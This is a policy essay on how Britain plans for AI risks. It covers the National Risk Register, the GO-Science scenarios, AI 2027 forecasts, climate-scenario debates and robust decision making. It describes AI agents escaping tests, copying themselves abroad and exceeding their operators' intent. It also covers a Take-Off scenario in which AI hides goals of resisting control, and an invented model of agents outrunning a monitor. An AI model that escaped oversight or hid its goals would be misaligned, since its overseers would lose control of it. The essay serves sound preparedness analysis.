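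By July, more than 125 British lawmakers supported a campaign to have superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) recognised as a threat to national and global security (Ahmed, 2026, in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign with the group ControlAI, also wants legal guardrails and more investment in British AI. An entry in the National Risk Register would be one form of recognition, though the campaign's demands go well beyond emergency planning.

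The register came out on 14 July, the day after the week in which OpenAI's agents used their improvised message board. In September, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself had all reported incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. All the incidents happened during testing or development. Narayan said that following existing security advice and monitoring thoroughly would almost certainly have prevented them, but added that the organisations affected had met their countries' cybersecurity standards. A hospital or water company therefore can't assume that meeting the same standards makes it safe.

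### Could loss of control have its own entry?

Officials have a case for leaving loss of control out of the register. The register's method requires a distinct event, a time period and a likelihood band, and all three are hard to specify for loss of control.

A government could gradually hand more decisions to AI systems over twenty years until nobody was able to take them back, without an emergency beginning on any particular day. This kind of loss of control belongs with the chronic risks, but other kinds are sudden. The government already separates chronic and acute risks for climate change, which is a chronic risk even though heatwaves and floods have their own acute entries, and the same division would work for AI.

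In one possible acute scenario, an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and copies itself to rented computers in several countries. While trying to finish its task, it disables software that many British hospitals share, and engineers need nine days to remove every copy of the agent. This scenario has a beginning, an end and consequences that hospitals can plan for. It is also no vaguer than the pandemic entry, which covers an unknown disease.

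It is harder to decide whether officials should look two years ahead or five, because an escaped agent is neither an ordinary accident nor a human attacker. The government uses two years for malicious threats because they change quickly, and AI changes quickly too. Narayan told Parliament that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that continued, models could complete tasks about 28 times as long after two years and about 4,000 times as long after five. Even a two-year estimate would be shaky, and officials would have to revise it often.

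The House of Lords Library considers the likelihood and severity of loss of control uncertain, but Australian researchers tried applying the British method to AI. According to The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), 64 experts judged five AI threats. They put the chance that developers would lose control of a model and that it would cause at least moderate harm in Australia at 10–20% over five years. The article compares this risk with pandemics in both likelihood and consequences.

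The likelihoods are not quite comparable, because "moderate" harm meant more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in economic cost, while the British pandemic figure is for a scenario with hundreds of thousands of deaths. If only one in ten of the Australian cases became a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1–2%, one band below the pandemic. The experts also made their estimate before the incidents of 2026, which might have changed their minds. Even so, the exercise shows that experts can fit loss of control into the method, as long as they specify how much harm they mean.

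Being unsure which likelihood band the scenario belongs in is a poor reason to leave it out. The bands are wide, and a department could give a range that covers two of them. A cheap precaution may not need a precise estimate, as with the security audits in the earlier example. A £20 million preparation programme that halved a £10 billion loss would break even if the probability of that loss were 0.4%, so it would be worth funding whether the true probability was 1% or 20%.

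The better test is whether an entry would change what anyone does. Most of the damage in the hospital scenario would look like damage from an ordinary cyberattack, so hospitals would still switch to paper records and restore their systems from backups. If that were the whole response, a separate entry would add work but little protection.

Some of the response would differ, though. Police can't arrest an escaped agent or negotiate with it as they might with a ransomware gang. Officials might need the developer, perhaps in California, to explain how the model behaves, and they might need computer companies in several countries to shut down machines within hours. In the recent incidents, agents also coordinated with one another and tried to get people to act for them. A cyberattack plan that assumes a human attacker could leave out these problems, as the influenza plan left out testing and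 lockdowns.

The government now seems to accept at least part of this. In September it announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a team or system for responding to incidents with AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), from October, warns that a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the ones governments usually handle. It names loss of control as a risk to essential services and proposes looking at how organisations could report near misses.

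These plans weaken the claim that ministers will act only on risks in the national register. They also make the omission harder to defend, since the government evidently thinks that responding to an AI incident requires new skills. England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health providers, use the register to decide what to prepare for. Without a public scenario, each forum has to work out for itself how an AI incident might affect its area.

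The register is poorly suited to the most extreme version of loss of control, in which AI permanently takes power from humanity. The impact scale stops at 5, so human extinction would get the same score as the loss of drinking water. More importantly, generators and emergency teams would barely reduce the loss, so *r* is close to zero for nearly every precaution in an emergency plan. Money spent on this version should go mainly to prevention.

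Rules for developers are a more promising way to deal with the risk from superintelligence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons, November 2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety. The first is that the government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Another is that it lacks the power to restrict or stop the release of a dangerous model. Campaigners who fear superintelligence would gain more from such a power than from adding superintelligence to the register's risk matrix.

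I think the government should still add a limited, acute AI scenario, and it could test one before agreeing on a likelihood. It could give the scenario above to one hospital group and one local forum and ask them to respond using their existing cyberattack plans. If those plans worked, officials could cover escaped agents in the current cyber entries. If people didn't know whom to call or who could order a data centre to shut down, officials would have good reason to add a separate entry.

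## Scenario planning: futures published without probabilities

Britain's National Risk Register gives every scenario a likelihood, but the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) publishes AI scenarios without likelihoods. GO-Science uses scenario planning, in which planners write several contrasting futures and ask how their organisation would cope in each.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote scenarios in the 1950s to make officials think through how a nuclear war might start and what would happen next. Pierre Wack developed the method at the oil company Shell, where most managers in the early 1970s expected plentiful oil at steady prices. Wack's team described futures in which exporting countries held back supplies and prices jumped, and explained why those countries might want this. Prices did jump in 1973, and Shell was better prepared than most of its rivals. Wack used scenarios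 to change managers' assumptions, not to forecast, so a scenario failed if managers read it and went on thinking as before.

Shell avoided probabilities because they require a complete list of outcomes that don't overlap, and no one can write such a list for the distant future. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues likewise recommend using scenarios to rethink a strategy, not to predict the future. Shell's success in 1973 is the best-known evidence for the method, but it is only one case, and companies whose scenarios changed nothing have little reason to publicise them.

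### How GO-Science chose five futures

GO-Science first wrote AI scenarios in 2023, for an international summit on AI safety. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024, published April 2025) explains how it chose them. With help from more than 70 experts, staff grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five large ones: how capable AI will be, who will own and have access to it, how safe it will be, how widely people will use it, and how well countries will cooperate. They then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, giving 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations.

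Staff compared each outcome with every other outcome and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13 of the 32. Experts then voted for the five that were most varied and interesting. Nobody had to estimate a probability, but a few judgements about which outcomes fit together can have a large effect. For example, if the analysts decide that very capable AI can't coincide with low use, they remove eight combinations. Ruling out four pairs of outcomes can be enough to leave only 13.

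GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, updates the set. It has six uncertainties because GO-Science now treats job losses separately from how widely people use AI. It also scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Progress in AI by 2030 | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | AI adds little to economic growth, and a market correction hurts investment |
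| Open Frontier | Slows | Many companies and countries have strong models, and malicious use is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | The economy booms, but countries struggle to check that others follow shared safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Unemployment reaches recession levels while most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems |

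These futures are not a representative sample. GO-Science left largely favourable futures out of the original five to put policies under strain, and added Augmented Growth in 2026 for balance. Someone who treated the original five as equally likely would have been too pessimistic about AI.

The set also leaves out some combinations a planner might want to examine. GO-Science generally assumes that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, but accepts that laws, costs or distrust could prevent this. Take-Off combines the highest score for capability with the lowest scores for security and international cooperation. If a plan fails in Take-Off, a department therefore can't tell whether the cause is very capable AI, badly controlled AI or an arms race, unless it varies them one at a time.

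### Testing a policy against Take-Off

In Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. Developers don't notice that during training the leading system acquired the goals of resisting human control and gaining influence, and the system hides these goals well. Safety incidents look isolated and repairs seem to work. Competition between the United States and China also leads people to dismiss warnings and put the system in charge of critical services.

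GO-Science asks officials to suspend disbelief and work out how they would meet their objectives in this scenario. It asks them to identify where their plan would fail, who would suffer and what they could start, stop or change today. They then repeat the exercise with the other scenarios and look for actions that help in several of them.

Suppose the health department wants an AI system to decide which patients specialists see first, with a doctor approving each decision. In Take-Off, people "almost always rubber-stamp" recommendations they struggle to understand, so the doctor's approval offers little protection. The department might rehearse running hospitals with the system switched off. If the rehearsals cost £20 million and would prevent £4 billion of losses, their break-even probability is 0.5%. They would also help in Slow Burn, where AI agents sometimes act unexpectedly, and in Transformation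 Economy, where most users depend on two American companies. The department can therefore justify the rehearsals without knowing how likely Take-Off is.

A more expensive response would be to keep enough staff to sort every referral by hand. If this cost £2 billion and would prevent £20 billion of losses, but only in Take-Off, it would break even if Take-Off had a 10% probability. Officials can see from the scenario why they might want the extra staff, but they need some view of the odds to decide whether to pay for them.

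The Department of Health and Social Care has used three of the scenarios: Take-Off, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. It dropped the two in which progress slows because it considered how Britain would use advanced AI a more important question than whether advanced AI would exist. It then extended the three scenarios further into the future and checked them in interviews with clinicians, regulators, AI specialists and others. GO-Science describes this process in detail but gives no example of a policy that changed as a result. Such an example would be the best evidence that the scenarios work.

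### Why GO-Science gives no likelihoods

GO-Science puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its 2026 report. It argues that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, which planners can't resolve by collecting more data or calculating probabilities.

The design of the scenarios also makes probabilities awkward. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five, and one scenario could turn into another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government so that departments can test their own ideas against them. In its original report, GO-Science called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030, so none of the five is likely to happen exactly as written. Officials could still ask how likely something like Take-Off would be if Britain did nothing.

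The report still contains some judgements about likelihood. GO-Science says a few companies are "expected" to keep dominating the most advanced AI. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at that level, so a careful reader can infer that GO-Science thinks it less likely than some of the others. A department that reads only the scenarios could easily miss this.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), also gives no probabilities. It describes four trajectories, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Across them, AI in 2030 ranges from about as capable as it was in late 2025 to matching or surpassing people across most or all abilities. The paper treats all four as plausible because the evidence is too weak to discount any of them, and the experts consulted had little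 confidence in their own predictions.

The OECD has less reason than GO-Science to avoid probabilities, because its trajectories barely overlap and cover nearly everything that could happen to the pace of progress. Hobbs and colleagues show all four on the same scale, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Experts could give a probability for each part of that scale, even if they disagreed widely. A finance minister probably already knows that mass unemployment and business as usual are both worth considering, and the trajectories add little to that without probabilities.

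The two organisations also disagree about what is plausible. In GO-Science's report, published four months after the OECD's, even the lowest capability score means AI in 2030 that is "substantially more capable" than today's, which excludes a complete stall. Models have improved a great deal since the OECD stopped collecting evidence in October 2025, so progress could now stall only at a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues described.

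### "AI 2027": one story offered as a forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down. The authors had run about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than 100 people. They described their goal as "predictive accuracy".

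A note added to AI 2027 in November 2025 explains that when the story was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2026 or earlier, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that it is wrong, and the median is 2029. A reader who sees only the title would expect human-level AI two years before the median. The story's detail makes this mistake easier, as we would expect from the conjunction fallacy.

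Because the authors made specific predictions, they could check them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, which they later revised to about 75%. Their dates have moved in both directions since publication:

| Date of forecast | What they expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI most likely in 2027, with medians somewhat later |
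| Start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |

The rows cover different milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) counts AI as an automated coder when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar, reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

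The forecasters changed their minds in November mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was causing most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. The result was embarrassing, but they could recognise the error and look for its cause. The OECD had called acceleration plausible, so the same news could neither confirm its paper nor count against it.

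Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Take-Off, GO-Science's most extreme scenario, has a similar ability arriving in 2029. This one group of forecasters may be wrong, but officials who test their plans only against Take-Off could be preparing for slower change than the group expects. A rough probability for each date would have helped GO-Science check whether Take-Off was extreme enough.

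This forecast still wouldn't settle whether the health department should pay for extra staff, because Take-Off also requires the AI to have hidden goals and end up controlling hospital systems. Suppose the ability has a 50% chance of arriving in time. If there is then a one-in-ten chance of those other conditions being met, the overall probability is 5%, which is too low to justify spending £2 billion on extra staff. If that chance is one in three, the overall probability is about 17%, which is high enough. Officials would learn more from research on whether AI systems hide their goals, and on how hospitals use them, than from a more precise date.

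### What happened to climate scenarios

Climate scientists have argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios for far longer than AI researchers have. In 2000, researchers working for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. They said it was impossible to assign a likelihood to any of them.

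The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Supporters of probabilities often point out that politicians will otherwise make their own estimates to suit their politics. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the 40 scenarios.

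*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) sets out the case against probabilities more fully. Lempert and colleagues accepted probabilities for some physical quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which scientists can estimate by comparing models with temperature records since 1856. But future emissions depend on population, technology and politics, which influence one another and may not follow past trends. Lempert and colleagues also feared that politicians would treat any published probability as a fact about the world, and would trust whichever experts shared their values.

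Whether a probability is useful also depends on who needs it. The likelihood of high emissions depends partly on what a large country itself does, so the country can't use that probability to decide how to act. But a city deciding how high to build a sea wall has almost no influence over global emissions, and it needs to know the odds.

The history of the climate scenario RCP8.5 gives some support to each side. Researchers developed it around 2010 as a high-end case in which coal use grows roughly fivefold by 2100, but many scientists and journalists described it as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading. They argued that RCP8.5 was increasingly implausible and that researchers should stop presenting it as the likely result of weak climate policy.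 Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in another journal that the scenario closely matched total emissions since 2005 and was still useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters answered that a good match with past emissions didn't make the scenario's later emissions credible.

Schneider's supporters can argue that they predicted what happened. Without official probabilities, many users supplied their own and treated an extreme case as the expected one. This matters little to a scientist studying how ice sheets respond to extreme heat, but it can seriously mislead a government estimating the likely cost of climate damage.

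On the other hand, an official probability for RCP8.5 published in 2010 might have been badly wrong. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* explains that renewable energy has grown much faster than expected because its costs fell. Experts who didn't foresee this would probably have set the probability too high, and publishing it as an official figure would have given their mistake more authority.

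### Retiring a scenario for being too unlikely

The researchers who design scenarios for the world's main climate models dropped their old highest-emissions scenario this year. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, call its emissions "implausible", given cheaper renewables, new climate policies and recent trends in emissions. They replaced it with a lower one, in which governments abandon some of their current policies. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, reports that the old scenarios led to between 1.5 and 4.7°C of warming by 2100, and the seven new ones to between 1.6 and 3.3°C.

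Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". A plausible scenario must therefore meet a minimum probability, but they don't say whether that minimum is 5% or 0.01%. They give no probabilities for the new scenarios, because estimating them requires subjective judgements that climate researchers don't widely share. But they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than the ones in between, and they invite other researchers to estimate by how much.

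When judging plausibility, they also assume that climate change does no damage, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate that damage. This assumption matters most for the hottest scenarios, where floods and crop failures might shrink the economy and therefore its emissions. GO-Science similarly assumed that the British government would do nothing. Both assumptions make the scenarios easier to use but harder to treat as forecasts.

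Critics have reached different conclusions about what is plausible. Pielke (2026), in *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, counts a scenario as plausible only if it is consistent with recent emissions and near-term projections. No scenario that passes this test has median warming above 3°C, so the new high scenario would fail. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, also criticises Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells for calling the new scenarios "forecasts" in a newspaper article, and fears that people will use them to bring RCP8.5 back. If Hausfather, a climate scientist who spent years correcting misreadings of RCP8.5, can call scenarios "forecasts", less careful readers will probably make the same mistake.

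Politicians have misread the change too. In May, President Trump said "good riddance" to RCP8.5, as McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) report in *Factcheck*. According to Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*, Trump also claimed that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Nobody had officially offered RCP8.5 as a forecast, so dropping it did not amount to admitting that a forecast had failed. A published probability would have made this easier to explain. If scientists had called RCP8.5 a 5% risk in 2010, its retirement would look like good news rather than an admission of error, although a politician could distort a probability too.

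The new range can also make people complacent. Its upper end, 3.3°C, is a central estimate for the highest scenario, and the climate may respond more strongly than expected. Under the medium scenario, in which current policies continue, Hausfather reports a one-in-four chance of more than 4°C by 2150. Climate scientists are willing to give this probability because it depends on physics once the emissions are specified.

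A planner can combine it with their own judgement about emissions. Suppose a city could strengthen its sea wall for £500 million, which would prevent losses worth £10 billion in today's money if warming passed 4°C by 2150. The break-even probability is 5%. Someone who gives the medium scenario a 60% chance already has a 15% chance of passing 4°C, before counting any hotter scenario. The stronger wall is worth building even if the medium scenario's chance is only 30%. AI researchers could similarly estimate how likely a disaster would be in each of GO-Science's scenarios and leave users to decide how likely each scenario is.

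### Does "plausible" hide a probability?

Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, try to get past the "infertile distinctions" between planners who use probabilities and those who refuse to. They argue that plausibility and probability suit different purposes. Managers who have never questioned their assumptions may gain most from a plausible story about how those assumptions could fail, and attaching a probability too early gives them an excuse to ignore the story. An insurer, however, needs a probability to set a price.

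This explains much of the trouble with RCP8.5, which was a reasonable choice for exploring extremes but a poor one for estimating what would probably happen. But one scenario often has to serve both purposes. The health department might use Take-Off to discover that a doctor's approval offers little protection, and then to ask the Treasury for £2 billion. Officials need a probability for the funding request, which the story may already have led them to overestimate.

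The main objection is Sunstein's objection to credibility tests, that anyone who applies them is already judging probability. The climate researchers come close to admitting this in their definition of "plausible". GO-Science called its original scenarios plausible because the experts it consulted generally felt that they "could happen". Taken literally, that test would allow almost anything physically possible, so the experts must have applied a stricter standard. Nobody can tell how strict it was or whether they all applied the same one.

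Some researchers reply that plausibility is different from probability. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) counts a scenario as plausible enough if there is sufficient evidence to consider it "occurrable". Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised a person would be if something happened. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a planner who thinks of a new outcome must take some probability away from the others. But a planner might be unsurprised by any of five futures, and thinking of a sixth wouldn't make the first five more surprising.

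Shackle's idea gives planners a coherent way to keep adding scenarios when they suspect their list is incomplete. It is less helpful when they have to decide how much to spend on each one. A person might not be surprised by rain tomorrow or by a burst pipe next year, but would still be foolish to spend the same amount preparing for each.

Scenario writers could remove much of the confusion, without ranking their scenarios, by publishing the lowest probability at which they would still include a future of a given kind. If GO-Science said that it had left out anything below about 1%, the health department would know that its £20 million rehearsals, which break even at 0.5%, were worth paying for. It would also know that it needed more evidence before hiring the extra staff. Experts would disagree about which futures reach 1%, but they would be using the same threshold.

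## Robust decision making: finding the futures in which a plan fails

GO-Science asks officials to test a policy in five futures that experts chose in advance. In robust decision making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts use a computer model to test a policy in hundreds or thousands of futures and find the ones where it fails. They don't have to estimate how likely those futures are until the end. RDM is the most developed form of the decision-first view.

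The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of combat. In April 1982 Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set off on a two-month voyage to retake them. Everyone knew which forces each side had, so sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how such insight could be useful if nobody trusted the predictions. RDM's answer is that analysts can use even a poor forecasting model to discover that a plan depends on an assumption that might be wrong. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the aim as better decisions, not better predictions.

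### The order of the steps

An RDM study has five steps, although planners often go back and repeat some of them:

1. State the plan, its goals and what would count as failure.
2. List the uncertain assumptions, choose a range for each, and run the model with many combinations of them.
3. Find the conditions that most of the failures share.
4. Run alternative plans through the same futures.
5. Ask how likely the conditions for failure would have to be to justify changing the plan.

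Conventional analysis starts with probabilities, so people who dislike a policy can attack the forecast instead. With RDM, an optimist and a pessimist can look at the same model runs and may find that they prefer the same plan.

The last step uses a version of the break-even probability. Suppose a plan costs $3.2 billion in ordinary futures and $4.5 billion in the ones where it fails. An alternative costs $3.3 billion in ordinary futures and $3.6 billion in the others. Choosing the alternative therefore costs an extra *d* = $0.1 billion if things go normally and saves *s* = $0.9 billion if they don't. It is the better choice when *ps* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*, so the break-even probability is

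p* = d / (d + s) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 10%

Planners also need a rule for comparing plans across so many futures. Under minimax regret, a single extreme future could determine which plan is chosen. Analysts using RDM more often count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below some limit. Under that rule, a consultant who invents a $100 trillion disaster adds only one bad future to a list of thousands. If the disaster is real, however, this is a drawback, because a plan can pass in nearly every future and still fail in the one that matters most.

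### Scenario discovery

A thousand runs produce a table too large to read, so analysts use scenario discovery, a statistical search for a short description of the failures. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines the resulting scenarios as sets of futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals. These scenarios are specific to one plan, whereas GO-Science wrote its Take-Off scenario before it knew which policies officials would test.

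The usual algorithm is PRIM (Patient Rule Induction Method), which starts with a "box" containing every run. It then compares several slightly smaller boxes, keeps the one with the greatest improvement and repeats the process, according to TMIP-EMAT, a software package for transport planners. Suppose a water plan fails in 20 of 100 futures. If the plan succeeds in all ten of the wettest futures, cutting them raises the failure rate from 20% to 22% (20 of 90). If it fails in six of the ten hottest futures, cutting those instead would lower the rate to 16% (14 of 90). PRIM would therefore cut the wettest futures and look for the next slice to cut.

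Analysts judge a box by two measures. Coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains, and density is the share of futures in the box that are failures. Some invented boxes for the water plan show how they pull against each other:

| Description of the box | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every future | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| Rainfall drops by more than 5% | 40 | 18 | 90% | 45% |
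| Rainfall drops by more than 10%, and imports shrink | 16 | 12 | 60% | 75% |
| The same, and the population grows quickly | 8 | 8 | 40% | 100% |

A planner who wants to avoid surprises needs high coverage, but a trigger for an expensive response needs high density, or the response will often be a waste. Lempert (2016) adds that people must be able to understand the description, so it should usually mention few assumptions. In a worked example in EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, PRIM searches 882 runs, 89 of which are cases of interest, and finds a box of 45 runs. All 45 are cases of interest, so the box has 100% density and 51% coverage, but it restricts six assumptions, which is more than most ministers would remember.

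A density of 75% means that three-quarters of the runs in the box failed. Readers can easily mistake it for a probability, but it doesn't measure how likely the real world is to end up in the box, and it could change if the analysts chose a different mix of runs.

### A Californian water agency

The best-known application concerns the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which served about 800,000 people in southern California and expected perhaps 300,000 more by 2025. More than half of its water came from the ground and about a third from imports. In its 2005 plan, the agency aimed to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water more than sixfold over 20 years. According to the summary in Uncertain Futures, the planners wanted to keep the chance of a shortage below 7% over 25 years. But they had not considered how climate change might affect the plan.

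Lempert and David Groves describe the analysis in *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (2010). The team built a monthly model of the region's water supply and demand from 2005 to 2040. They varied eight assumptions, including the weather, the agency's progress on recycling, the effect of climate change on imports, and percolation (the amount of rain that soaks into the groundwater). Results from 21 climate models suggested that by 2030 winter rainfall could rise by roughly 10% or fall by up to 20%.

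Early runs showed that the plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so the team concentrated on 200 drier futures. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) defines failure as a total cost above $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20% more than the agency would pay if all its assumptions held. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures. In one of the failures, supplying water cost $3.4 billion and shortages cost another $1.9 billion.

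*Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) used scenario discovery to trace 70% of these failures, or about 84 of the 120, to three conditions occurring together: a large drop in rainfall, a larger than expected effect of climate change on imports, and less percolation.

The researchers had also tried the traditional approach. They chose two driving forces by judgement, the climate and whether the agency met its goals, and combined them into four scenarios. In the hot, dry climate, the region ran short of water in 19% of years if the agency met its goals and in 42% if it missed them. This was useful because it showed that the goals were worth meeting. But the two forces left out imports and percolation, and the statistical search did not pick out the agency's success with recycling as one of its three conditions.

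The team then ran nine plans through the same 200 futures. Four of the plans were adaptive, meaning the agency would monitor its reserves and do more if their five-year average fell below a set level.

| Plan | Futures costing more than $3.75 billion |
|---|---|
| Current plan, never changed | 120 |
| Current plan, with more efficiency and stormwater capture if reserves fall | About 30 |
| Every improvement at once | Almost none |

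Lempert and Groves favoured a plan between the last two. The agency would speed up its recycling programme and the expansion of one of its groundwater stores, and add the other measures only if the monitoring pointed to shortages. This plan removed more than 80% of the failures.

The agency decided to spend more on efficiency in the near term, monitor the results and adapt later. It did not need to agree on a probability first, because it expected many local measures to cost less than importing water, so acting early would save money even if the climate hardly changed. The obstacles were finding staff time and winning political support. The case is good evidence that RDM can find a weakness and a sensible fix. It hardly tests the fifth step, because the agency would have had to argue about the odds if the fix had been a reservoir that cost an extra $1 billion.

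Other water planners have since adopted the method. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* reports that the district, which imports water for the region, has used this family of methods since its 2010 plan. *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* describes how analysts ran the district's main planning model over many thousands of cases for that plan, to help the district decide when to revisit its investments. Repeat use suggests that planners find the method worthwhile. It is harder to establish whether their customers will have more reliable water, because nobody can observe the same region under a different plan.

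### Do people decide better this way?

The researchers surveyed managers, local politicians and residents at workshops on the Inland Empire study. Participants found scenario discovery more useful for planning than traditional scenarios, but they strongly disagreed that it was easy to explain to decision-makers. This is a serious drawback for a method meant to help people with different views talk to one another.

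After the final workshop, 75% of participants thought the agency was better able to manage climate change than they had believed before, and 40% thought a bad outcome was more likely. Some may have learned from the climate projections. But they had also just seen a map of the ways the plan could fail, which may have influenced them as the invasion story influenced the forecasters in Istanbul. An analyst who sets probabilities aside until the last step may already have changed the participants' estimates.

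Phadnis et al. (2017) reviewed the literature and found only three controlled experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with student subjects. Two tested whether scenarios changed people's confidence and came to opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios made people less sensitive to how a choice was worded, and participants rated their own decisions as better.

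*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts by asking participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with several goals to balance and great uncertainty. One version of the computer tool they used gave best-estimate probabilities, and the other gave alternative scenarios. RDM's developers cite the experiment as evidence that people who think about possibilities instead of probabilities consider a wider range of futures, including uncomfortable ones.

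This supports using scenarios to get planners to question their assumptions. It is weaker evidence that scenarios lead to better decisions, because the fishery was imaginary and the researchers chose how it worked. According to Columbia University's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, they planned to measure how often people found the successful adaptive strategy, which counted as the "right" decision. In a fishery where the forecast was accurate and adapting was expensive, considering a wide range of futures could have led people to a worse choice.

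### An illustration: stopping AI agents before they escape

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of an AI safety policy. Two posts on the forum LessWrong argue for one but report no results. *Rebooting AI Governance* argues that the methods suit AI because its effects depend on society as well as technology. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* suggests building a software model that many AI governance think tanks could use to generate thousands of scenarios.

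The following example shows how a safeguard plan could go through the five steps. It is an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. Suppose a developer tests AI agents in an isolated environment. A monitor alerts staff to suspicious behaviour, and the staff then stop the test. The plan fails if the agents get out first. The developer is unsure about three things:

| Assumption | Possible values, in hours |
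|---|---|
| Time the agents need to escape, once they start trying | 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 |
| Time until the monitor raises an alert | 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 or 7.5 |
| Time staff then take to stop the test | 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 |

These values combine into 100 futures. The plan fails in the 50 where the alert and the response together take longer than the escape. Most of these failures occur when the agents need no more than four hours to escape. The box defined by that condition contains 40 futures, 35 of which are failures, so its coverage is 70% and its density is about 88%.

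The developer can now compare alternatives.

| Plan | Failures in all 100 futures | Failures in the 40 fast-escape futures |
|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 50 | 35 |
| Staff on duty day and night, who always respond within an hour | 30 | 25 |
| Test stops automatically when the monitor raises an alert | 15 | 15 |
| Automatic stop, and a monitor that always raises the alert within 1.5 hours | 0 | 0 |

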